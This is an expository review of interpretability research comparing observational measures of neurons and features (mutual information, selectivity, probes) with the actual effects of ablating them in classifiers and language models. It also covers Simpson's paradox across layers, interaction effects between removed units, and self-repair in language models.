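The prediction failed when all the hidden units of a network were ranked together. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy did about as much damage as removing 101 at random (a gap of −0.19 points). In networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the gap was −51.2 points, so removing the supposedly unimportant units did far more damage than removing random ones. Ranking by mutual information gave broadly similar results. Ranking by KL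 selectivity was about as good as choosing at random.

When they ranked each layer separately, the prediction mostly worked. These are the gaps after removing 80 of the 100 units in the first hidden layer:

| Networks | Measure | Lowest-ranked first | Highest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | Mutual information | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, weight decay | KL selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |
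| MNIST, sigmoid, weight decay, mean ablation | Mutual information | +10 | −11 |

For the MNIST networks with dropout, the two orders differ by almost 70 points. Both gaps for these networks have a p-value of 7.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, the smallest the test normally gives for 50 networks. That value occurs only if the gap has the same sign in all 50, so the finding does not depend on a few lucky runs.

Amjad and colleagues published the final version of the study in a journal in 2021. Its main conclusion is the same as in an earlier version, but it adds two network designs and a significance test for each gap. In the earlier version, removing units with little mutual information from the whole MNIST network looked slightly worse than random removal even without dropout, but the final version shows no clear difference.

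### Why mixing layers reverses the result

A measure can predict the effects of removal when comparing units within any one layer, but fail when comparing units across the whole network. The table illustrates this with an invented network that has two layers of three units each. The last column gives the accuracy lost when only that unit is removed.

| Layer | Unit | Mutual information with the class (bits) | Accuracy lost (points) |
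|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.05 | 6 |
| 1 | B | 0.10 | 8 |
| 1 | C | 0.15 | 10 |
| 2 | D | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | E | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | F | 0.60 | 3 |

Within each layer, the correlation between a unit's information and the damage done by removing it is exactly +1, but across all six units it is −0.78. Every unit in layer 2 has more information than any unit in layer 1, yet removing it does less damage. When the layers are pooled, this difference between them outweighs the pattern within them, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

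Amjad and colleagues found that mutual information per unit in trained networks generally rises from layer to layer, because early units respond to general features, such as strokes, which later units combine into more class-specific features. They also found that removing units does less harm in later layers. After 80 random removals in the MNIST networks with dropout, accuracy was 28.9 points lower when the units came from the first hidden layer than when they came from the second. Removing the 50 lowest-ranked units of the second layer had a negligible effect.

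Redundancy probably explains why individual units in a later layer can hold more information about the class and yet matter less when removed. By the data processing inequality, a later layer as a whole can't hold more information about the class than an earlier one. If its individual units do hold more, a larger share of that information is likely to be duplicated across units, so the network can lose some of them without losing the information.

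This also explains the gap of −51.2 points. In the networks with dropout, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit, and the pattern for entropy was similar. The 101 lowest-ranked units therefore make up almost the whole first layer. A network without its first layer gives the same answer for every image and is right about one time in ten, while random removal leaves roughly half of each layer in place. The gap therefore mostly measures the effect of losing a layer, and it provides very little evidence about whether information predicts a unit's importance.

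It therefore makes sense to rank units only against others in the same layer. Pruning by any measure that changes with depth would have the same problem.

### How much the layers explain

Amjad and colleagues present their result as compatible with that of Morcos and colleagues, and the pooled correlations do agree. In the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, later layers had more selective filters, but removing filters from early layers did more damage. Under these conditions, the correlation pooled across layers can have the opposite sign from the correlations within layers.

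But Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. They found that most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, and that there was no relationship in the later ones. Simpson's paradox can't explain correlations within a single layer, because they don't come from mixing layers. Something else must differ between the studies, and there are several candidates. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time, while the gaps in the table come from removing 80% of a layer. Amjad and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, while Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were convolutional and used batch normalisation, which seems to weaken the relationship.

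Batch normalisation is one of several exceptions in Amjad and colleagues' own study. In MNIST networks trained with batch normalisation and dropout, removing 80 first-layer units with low KL selectivity was no different from removing 80 at random, and even removing the 80 most selective lowered performance by only 13 points. Safaai and colleagues' pruning results, also from convolutional classifiers, are consistent with this.

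Setting units to zero gave inconsistent results in sigmoid networks. In one case, removing first-layer units with low entropy was 42.8 points worse than removing random ones. A likely reason is that a sigmoid unit with low entropy can have an output close to 1 for every image. The next layer would then have learned to treat that output as a constant, and setting it to zero would disrupt that layer on every image. Mean ablation barely changes the output of such a unit, and with this method the sigmoid networks in the last row of the table showed the expected pattern, though more weakly than the ReLU networks.

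A unit's information can also fail to predict the effect of removing it when units within a layer are redundant or synergistic. In the second hidden layer of the MNIST networks, the order of removal made no difference, which Amjad and colleagues attribute to redundancy. In the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks with weight decay, removing the least informative units first was no better than removing the most informative first, and removing units at random was better than both. Accuracy fell almost linearly as units were removed. Amjad and colleagues suspect that the cause is synergy, which scores for single units don't capture.

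In the first layer of a smaller FashionMNIST network, with 20 units per hidden layer and dropout, removing the units with high KL selectivity did less harm than removing random ones, the opposite of what was predicted. The researchers think that a network this small needs each first-layer unit to serve more than one class. If so, the value of selectivity depends on the network's capacity.

Some of the measure's correct predictions could also be made by counting how often each unit is on. Setting a ReLU unit to zero changes nothing for any image on which the unit was already off. A unit that is always off has no information about any variable, and removing it has no effect, so the measure's prediction is always correct for such a unit. In the earlier version of the study, only about 70 of the 250 units in one CIFAR-10 layer were counted as active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, and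 removing all the others did almost nothing, as either method would have predicted.

Dead units can't explain the whole result, because they score zero on both mutual information and entropy, yet mutual information separated important from unimportant units better than entropy did in the FashionMNIST networks. But a unit that is always on also has zero entropy, and such a unit may matter a lot to the network. Ranking units by average activation would have been a better control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 70-point difference on MNIST is due to information about the class and how much to activity of any kind.

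### Changing selectivity instead of measuring it

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argue that removing units from a trained network can't show whether it is good for a network to have selective units, or whether the network needed to learn them. A network that developed a selective unit during training may depend on it, even though another network could do the same task without any selective units.

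They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity index).

They averaged selectivity over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. Training rewards selective units when α is positive and penalises them when it is negative, and the size of α sets how strongly. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective for the network to name a class. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

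Leavitt and Morcos found that penalising selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried, even when the reward was small.

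These results are strong evidence about what networks need, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing a selective unit from an ordinary network, because the penalty produces a network that solves the task differently. Even if a network can be trained to work without selective units, it doesn't follow that an existing network would still work well after losing one.

The selectivity index is also an imperfect measure of information, because training can lower it by raising a unit's baseline, which removes no information. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, and found that even the most selective combinations they could find had become less selective. So the penalty did more than move selectivity to where the index doesn't measure it, but an index near zero still doesn't mean that the units carry no information about the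 class.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that the selectivity of single neurons may be a misleading guide to how networks function. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). If so, some selective units in a trained network could be left over from when they were useful. They would still carry information about the class, but removing them would have little effect because the network no longer relies on them much.

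### Activations and contributions in newer classifiers

The networks in the original dispute are small and old by 2026 standards, and many image classifiers are now transformers. *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with contribution decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compared what units represent with what they do in a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B. Both networks sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

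Melander and colleagues' method starts from a unit's contribution to the output. In its simplest form, this is the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation. If a unit has an activation of 3 and the score for "panda" falls by 2 for each unit of activation, the contribution is −6. The unit may be more active for pandas than for anything else, and so carry a lot of information about them, while lowering the panda score. Melander and colleagues used a refined version, integrated gradients, which computes the gradient at ten steps from a blank starting point to the actual input, so that contributions add up to the output score.

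Next they looked for groups of units that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions recorded for 50,000 images. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each input from a few components. Each component, or mode, is a weighted list of units. For comparison, they trained another autoencoder on the activations. To target a class, they removed the units with the largest weights in the mode that correlated most closely with that class.

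In ResNet-50, contribution modes identified the channels that a class depended on better than activation modes did. Removing 2% of the channels in a layer, selected using the contribution modes for the class "black widow", eliminated most of the network's ability to recognise the spider and left other classes largely intact. Activation modes also identified relevant channels, but more had to be removed to get the same effect.

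In the vision transformer, Melander and colleagues removed between 1% and 99% of the dimensions in a layer and compared the loss of accuracy on the target class with the loss on a randomly chosen other class. They began with the running total that the transformer's components share. Towards the last layers, the activation modes correlated increasingly closely with the classes, and more so than the contribution modes did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the dimensions that the activation modes picked out hurt *other* classes more than the target class, even though the recordings had made these dimensions look like the best ones to remove. The contribution modes picked out dimensions whose removal did hurt the target class, and they generally became better at this with depth.

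Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active dimensions in late layers work like inhibitory neurons, which carry information about a feature in order to suppress it. The same difficulty arose in *Fairness Pruning*, where a neuron's score did not indicate the direction of its effect.

The transformer experiment was small, with six trials per layer, ten classes per trial and ten images per class, and it removed groups of dimensions rather than single ones. It also measured the correlation between a mode and a class rather than mutual information. The comparison somewhat favors contributions over activations, because a gradient already estimates how a change in the unit would affect the output. Contributions therefore include information about the weights that recorded activations don't provide. That advantage explains why contributions did well, but not why the activation modes became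 worse targets as they came to represent the classes better.

In the transformer's MLP layers, the layers of ordinary hidden units between its attention layers, both kinds of mode eventually failed. Removing one block's entire MLP layer reduced the network's performance by only about 10%, so there was little damage to predict. Up to the tenth of the twelve blocks, the contribution modes came closer to that limit than the activation modes. In the last blocks, removing the units that either kind of mode pointed to affected the target class no more than any other, although both kinds still correlated closely with the classes. Melander and colleagues think the parts that determine the answer may have moved into the running total by this depth. The MLP units would then still carry clear information about what is in the picture but have little further effect on the answer.

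## Information that can be read and information that is used in language models

Language model researchers describe the gap between what units represent and what removing them does as the difference between decodable and used information. A property of a text is decodable if a probe can learn to predict it from the model's activations, and the model uses it if changing the information about it in the activations changes the output.

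### Neurons ranked by a probe

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues made an early comparison between the information that can be read from a model and the information the model uses. They studied recurrent translation and language models, the forerunners of transformers. They recorded the activations for each word and trained a linear probe to predict its part of speech. Then they ranked the neurons, meaning the individual dimensions of the recorded activations, by the size of the probe's weights.

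On English text in a translation model, the probe identified a word's part of speech correctly 93.5% of the time, but guessing each word's most common part of speech was right 91.6% of the time. Any activations that identify a word also reveal its usual part of speech, whether or not later layers use grammar. The information was also spread across many neurons. A probe retrained on the top tenth of the neurons scored 89.1%, and one retrained on the bottom tenth still scored 80.6%.

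Dalvi and colleagues then zeroed neurons in the translation model itself, a few more at a time. For comparison, they also ranked neurons by a method that needs no labels. They trained three models on different parts of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, on the theory that separately trained networks converge on what the task requires. Removing the top 50 neurons in this ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard score, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

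Removing neurons in the probe's order did less damage than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. The probe's ranking may therefore contain some information about what the model uses. It's hard to tell how much, because Dalvi and colleagues did not include a random order in this comparison, and BLEU measures overall translation quality, not how well the translation handles parts of speech. The cross-model ranking, which was based on recordings alone, did identify neurons that the model badly needed, though they weren't the ones that best revealed a linguistic property.

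### Removing a property from a whole layer

If many neurons hold the same information, removing a few of them can't show whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore tried to remove the property itself. They worked with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the surrounding text, and followed these steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the last layer's activations.
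2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on. For a single direction w, this turns the activations h into h − (w·h / w·w) w, from which that probe can read nothing.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the layer that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%. All figures below except the number of directions are percentages:

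| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
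| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of decodable information that the model doesn't use. A probe identified them far better than chance, but removing the information about them didn't hurt the model's performance.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, evidently a percentage, with a p-value of 0.871. Their table gives a correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and lost word accuracy. With only six properties, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8.

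Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a probe has learned. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but it is only 7 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, while the probe for grammatical relations is 65 points more accurate. Ranking the properties by this margin instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage. But that figure is unreliable too, because the damage rises in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, and removing 738 of 768 directions would ruin almost any representation.

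*Probing via Prompting* (2022) avoids this problem by removing the same number of attention heads for every property, 96 of the 144 in GPT-2. It also found that probe accuracy did not reflect how much removing the heads worsened the language model's performance. But heads that are essential for one property can also carry information about others, so the damage from removing them isn't specific to that property.

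Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. In the table above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The difference is small, but it suggests that BERT uses a little of this information when it can't see the word.

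A removal method can mislead by removing too much or too little. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones the original method chose. Because the random directions are the control, those cases provide no evidence that the model uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, did not have this problem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removing a single direction removed too little, since the information remained fully decodable from the others. Unchanged behaviour after such a removal would not show whether the model uses the information.

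### Rankings for decoding and for intervening

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, returned to individual neurons. They asked whether the neurons that best reveal a property are also the best ones to alter. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT, and their properties were grammatical ones such as tense and gender. They compared three rankings, all based on recordings alone:

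- "Linear" uses the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did.
- "Gaussian" adds one neuron at a time, always the one that most improves a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions.
- "Probeless" uses the difference between a neuron's mean activations for different labels, without training a probe.

Gaussian was the best ranking for decoding a property from a small set of neurons, and Probeless was usually behind the others.

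Ablation did not distinguish between the neuron rankings. In most cases the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's error rate. When errors appeared, they were mostly unrelated to the property. Ablating the lowest-ranked neurons first sometimes worked better than ablating the highest-ranked first.

They then shifted activations instead of zeroing them. To change a word's gender, they moved the selected neurons from one gender's mean towards and past the other's, by up to eight times the difference between the means. The intervention counted as a success if the model predicted a form of the same word with a different gender. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons succeeded for 37% of words. Zeroing the same 50 never succeeded and produced an error rate of 1%.

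Redundancy is a likely explanation. Zeroing a neuron removes some evidence of the word's gender, but other neurons still supply it. Shifting the neuron adds strong evidence of the wrong gender, which can outweigh the evidence from other neurons. The same neurons can therefore have little effect when zeroed but a large effect when shifted.

With this intervention, all three rankings predicted the effect to some extent. Top-ranked neurons always worked better than random ones, and the lowest-ranked neurons had no effect. Of the nine cases that Antverg and Belinkov tabulate, Probeless had the highest success rate in five and Linear in four, while Gaussian never came first, although it was the best for decoding from small sets of neurons.

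However, the experiment favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activations for different labels, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference, so Probeless selects the neurons that will move furthest. The intervention may also put Gaussian at a disadvantage, because the spread of a neuron's activations can indicate the label even when the means are the same. The study therefore shows that the best ranking for decoding need not be the best for a particular intervention, but it does not show that Probeless finds the neurons the model uses most.

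### Information gain and ablation in five recent models

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, made the comparison using mutual information itself. They tested five models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Each prompt contained a record with a website's domain name and its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and the model had to copy one of the two.

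The study began with attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. It zeroed each head in turn and kept those that mattered more for this task than for three control tasks. After a further check on whether a head merely responded to network vocabulary, one to nine heads per model remained. A neuron in this study is one dimension of such a head's output.

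They ranked the neurons in the remaining heads in two ways. The observational score is information gain, which is another name for the mutual information between the type of prompt (a question about a network record or an arithmetic problem) and the neuron's activation. They sorted the activations into eight bins that each held an equal share of the prompts. The interventional score is the average fall in the log-probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of one) when the neuron is zero. These are the top neurons, written as layer / head / dimension:

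| Model | Heads kept | Top neuron by ablation | Top neuron by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 15 / 1 / 0 | 15 / 1 / 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 29 / 12 / 82 | 29 / 12 / 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 23 / 15 / 8 | 19 / 4 / 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | 32 / 2 / 141 | 32 / 2 / 7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 30 / 0 / 183 | 30 / 0 / 48 |

The rankings agree on the neuron in one model and on the head in three others. The agreement on heads is weaker than it looks because only one head was left in Qwen3-8B and only two in Gemma-4-E2B. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, so no single neuron is special.

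They also trained detectors to recognise retrieval prompts from the activations, then tested them, without retraining, on 500 new records from another source and 500 new trivia questions. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random retrieval prompt above a random non-retrieval prompt. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Top neuron by ablation, original data | Random neuron in the same head, original data | Top neuron by ablation, new data | All kept heads, new data |
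|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

On the original data, the neuron chosen by ablation was highly informative in four of the five models, and much more informative than a random neuron. Importance and information are therefore more closely related here than one exact match in five models suggests. Kadir and colleagues also built a detector from the neuron with the highest information gain, but report no results for it.

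The single-neuron detectors did much worse on the new data. In Qwen3.5-9B, the AUC of 0.285 means the relationship had reversed rather than disappeared, because a detector with the opposite rule would have scored 0.715. The information in a neuron depends on the prompts used to measure it, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold for another.

### Why the two rankings might disagree

The rankings of Kadir and colleagues might disagree even if information predicted the effect of removal perfectly, because the two scores concern different variables. Information gain measures how well a neuron distinguishes record questions from arithmetic, while the ablation score measures how much the neuron helps the model answer a record question correctly. A hypothetical neuron that is 1 whenever the prompt contains a record and 0 otherwise has 1 bit of information about the type of prompt and none about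 which address is correct. The answer might depend on another neuron that holds the first digits of the address but reveals less about the type of prompt.

The arithmetic prompts contain no record, so many neurons may distinguish the two types perfectly. With equal numbers of each type, the middle boundary of the eight bins separates them, and every such neuron scores exactly 1 bit. A search for the highest score would then typically return whichever of these neurons comes first in the list. The neurons with the highest information gain are dimensions 0, 27, 1, 7 and 48, which are all low numbers for heads that probably have 128 dimensions or more. This is only circumstantial evidence of ties, and Kadir and colleagues don't mention any. But if there were ties, the choice of neuron was arbitrary, and even the one exact match might be due to how the neurons are numbered.

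The ablation ranking can also be unreliable, because when the model is almost certain of the right answer, even real effects are tiny, and random variation between prompts can determine which neuron comes first. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E2B, the log-probability of the right answer was about −0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99%. If removing a neuron lowers the answer's score relative to all alternatives by one logit, the unit of the model's raw scores, the log-probability falls by only 0.0002 when the starting probability is 99.99%, compared with 0.62 when it is 50%.

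Kadir and colleagues also measured information only at the last position in the prompt, where the answer begins, but zeroed the neuron at every position. A neuron might contribute to the answer while the model processes the record and be inactive by the last position.

Each model had only one run, and the published comparison covers only the top neuron in each ranking. Two rankings can agree closely overall and still have different top neurons, especially if several neurons have nearly the same score.

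### What a matched comparison would need

A fairer test would use the same target variable for both measurements. For example, a researcher could choose records whose addresses begin with one of two tokens and let M be that first token. She would measure each neuron's information about M at every position where she plans to ablate the neuron. After ablating it, she would measure how strongly the difference between the two tokens' logits depends on M. She would use logits because probabilities can hide the effects when the model is nearly certain.

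She would also need to include neurons from heads that seem unimportant. Kadir and colleagues kept only heads with large ablation effects, which excluded most of the neurons that could test whether low information predicts a small effect. She should compare whole rankings within each layer, not just the top neurons across layers, because both information and damage from ablation vary with depth.

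Repeating the measurements on separate samples of prompts would show how reliable each set of scores is. If information scores from two samples had a correlation of 0.9 and ablation scores had a correlation of 0.3, the observed correlation between information and ablation scores would be about √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.52 even if the underlying relationship were perfect. The effects of ablating single neurons are often close to the noise level, so a weak correlation is hard to interpret without this check.

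The effect should also be specific to M. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures specificity in a small model as the drop in the intended output divided by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the ablation did only general damage.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Much recent work studies sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Each feature is a direction d in a layer's activations, with a strength f that varies with the input. Researchers ablate a feature by replacing the activations h with h − f d.

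In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) trained a probe to predict the log-probability of the right answer, which they also measured after the intervention. This removed one mismatch between the probe and the intervention. They studied one layer in each of four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on tasks such as naming a country's capital.

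When an ablation had any effect, the probe correctly predicted whether the log-probability would rise or fall in only 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, while gradients were right in 91% to 97%. The probe scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe used only the last position, while the ablation acted at almost every position. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the features even though the gradient indicated a real effect. Almost all of these features were never active at the last position. Kadir and colleagues' study had the same mismatch in positions, and here it clearly affected the probe's predictions.

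The probe also greatly overestimated the size of the effects. For features chosen by an observational test, the gradient was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's fitted slope. A likely reason is that when a feature becomes stronger in ordinary text, many related features do too, so the slope fitted for one feature reflects their combined effect, while an intervention changes only that feature. Probes that averaged over all positions still overestimated the effects.

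Guo and colleagues also extend the argument about indistinguishable networks to continuous activations. Let F be the function that turns activations into the output, let x₁ be one recorded activation, and let ζ be a direction in which the recordings never vary. The function

F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

gives the same output as F for every recording, but its response to a push along ζ can be made as large or small as one likes. No observational score can distinguish the two. In their experiment, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the recordings varied in at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside these.

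Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a result more favourable to observation in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's, and by gradient. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, but chance would give fewer than one.

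They then removed 16 features at a time, while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively, and counted how often its answer switched between "True" and "False":

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation strength | 17.6% |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
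| Gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Alignment does not measure whether a feature is ever active, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. When the researchers also took activation strength into account, they could use the probe to identify the most effective features of all, without any information about how the model's output responds to changes. Removing the probe's entire direction switched 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing those 16 features did. Alignment alone does not measure how much information a feature carries, so its poor result does not show that decodable information is a bad guide to the effect of removing a feature.

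The random features are a weak control for the same reason, as many of them may rarely be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies features linked to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Its control is stricter because it uses random features that are active about as often and as strongly as the ones being studied. In one case, removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched random features left it at 93.6% on average. A similar control in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment would show how much of the 17.6% comes from information about truth and how much from removing very active features. They tested only one layer of one model, so it is also unclear how far their result generalises.

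## What happens when several units are removed

Many of the experiments so far removed whole groups of units, but chose them by scores that describe one unit at a time. This assumes that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what the sum leaves out. If Y is the output of the intact network and Y(A) is the output without unit A, then for two units

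Y − Y(A,B) = [Y − Y(A)] + [Y − Y(B)] + interaction of A and B.

The interaction between two units is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A larger group has one interaction for every subset of two or more units, so a group of 10 has 10 single effects and 1,013 interactions. Measuring units one at a time reveals none of the interactions.

Their example is GPT-2 small on the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of those 26 heads with their outputs on an altered prompt, which lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 4.7 logits. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, the preference fell by only 3.68 logits, so also replacing the other 118 heads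 made the drop about 1 logit smaller.

### Three reasons why effects don't add up

Redundancy is present before any ablation, as in the earlier example where the network needs only one of two copies. Amjad and colleagues note that cumulative ablation often does more damage than the single ablations added together, and they cite an earlier experiment with the same result for pairs of neurons in a digit classifier.

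Compensation appears only when a unit is removed. Suppose unit A is 1, a later unit C computes ReLU(1 − A), and the output is A + C. C is 0 in the intact network but rises to 1 when A is removed, so the output stays at 1. C's weights don't change, only its input.

Removing one unit or both has the same effects in this network as in one with two redundant copies. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by removing A while holding the other unit at its normal value. With two copies the output persists, but here it falls to 0 because C can no longer rise.

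Units cancel when they push the output in opposite directions. In a purely additive network, cancellation causes no interaction as long as the researcher keeps track of signs. If removing one unit has an effect of +1 and removing another has an effect of −1, removing both has an effect of 0, which is their sum. The sum no longer matches the effect of removing both if she adds the sizes of the effects instead, or if she measures them by mutual information, as in the earlier example with M and −M.

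### Self-repair in language models

Compensation in language models is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the predicted word through the transformer's running total. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute their outputs. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation may also disrupt later layers that use the missing output.

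"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. The researchers ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. In most layers, this lowered the logit of the predicted word by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

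At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation is not always this regular, so researchers cannot correct for it in general with a single factor. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of the direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

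For many heads in later layers, the network partly compensated for the ablation. The amount of compensation varied between heads and, for the same head, from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablating them.

Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides the running total by a number S proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the divisor falls to S′ and all the other contributions count for more. Rushing and Nanda derive this formula for a head with no later layers to respond to it:

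change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other unit has compensated for its removal. They estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide.

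Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. A few neurons often did much of this repair on a given token, but the set varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

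### Backups and standing opposition

A neuron that subtracts 0.7x was already active before the ablation, so this form of self-repair is hard to separate from cancellation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is opposition that was already present before the ablation.

The researchers studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' true-or-false signal in steps rather than deleting them, moving it from its normal value through zero to the value for the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured how much each later component contributed. The contributions followed straight lines, which also predicted the results at steps not used to fit them. If a component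 were a backup that switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution would have stayed flat until the signal had dropped far enough. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these sloped in the compensating direction.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because the lines describe averages over hundreds of pairs of statements, while the noise was between individual tokens. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task, and chose components whose weights linked them to words about truth and falsehood.

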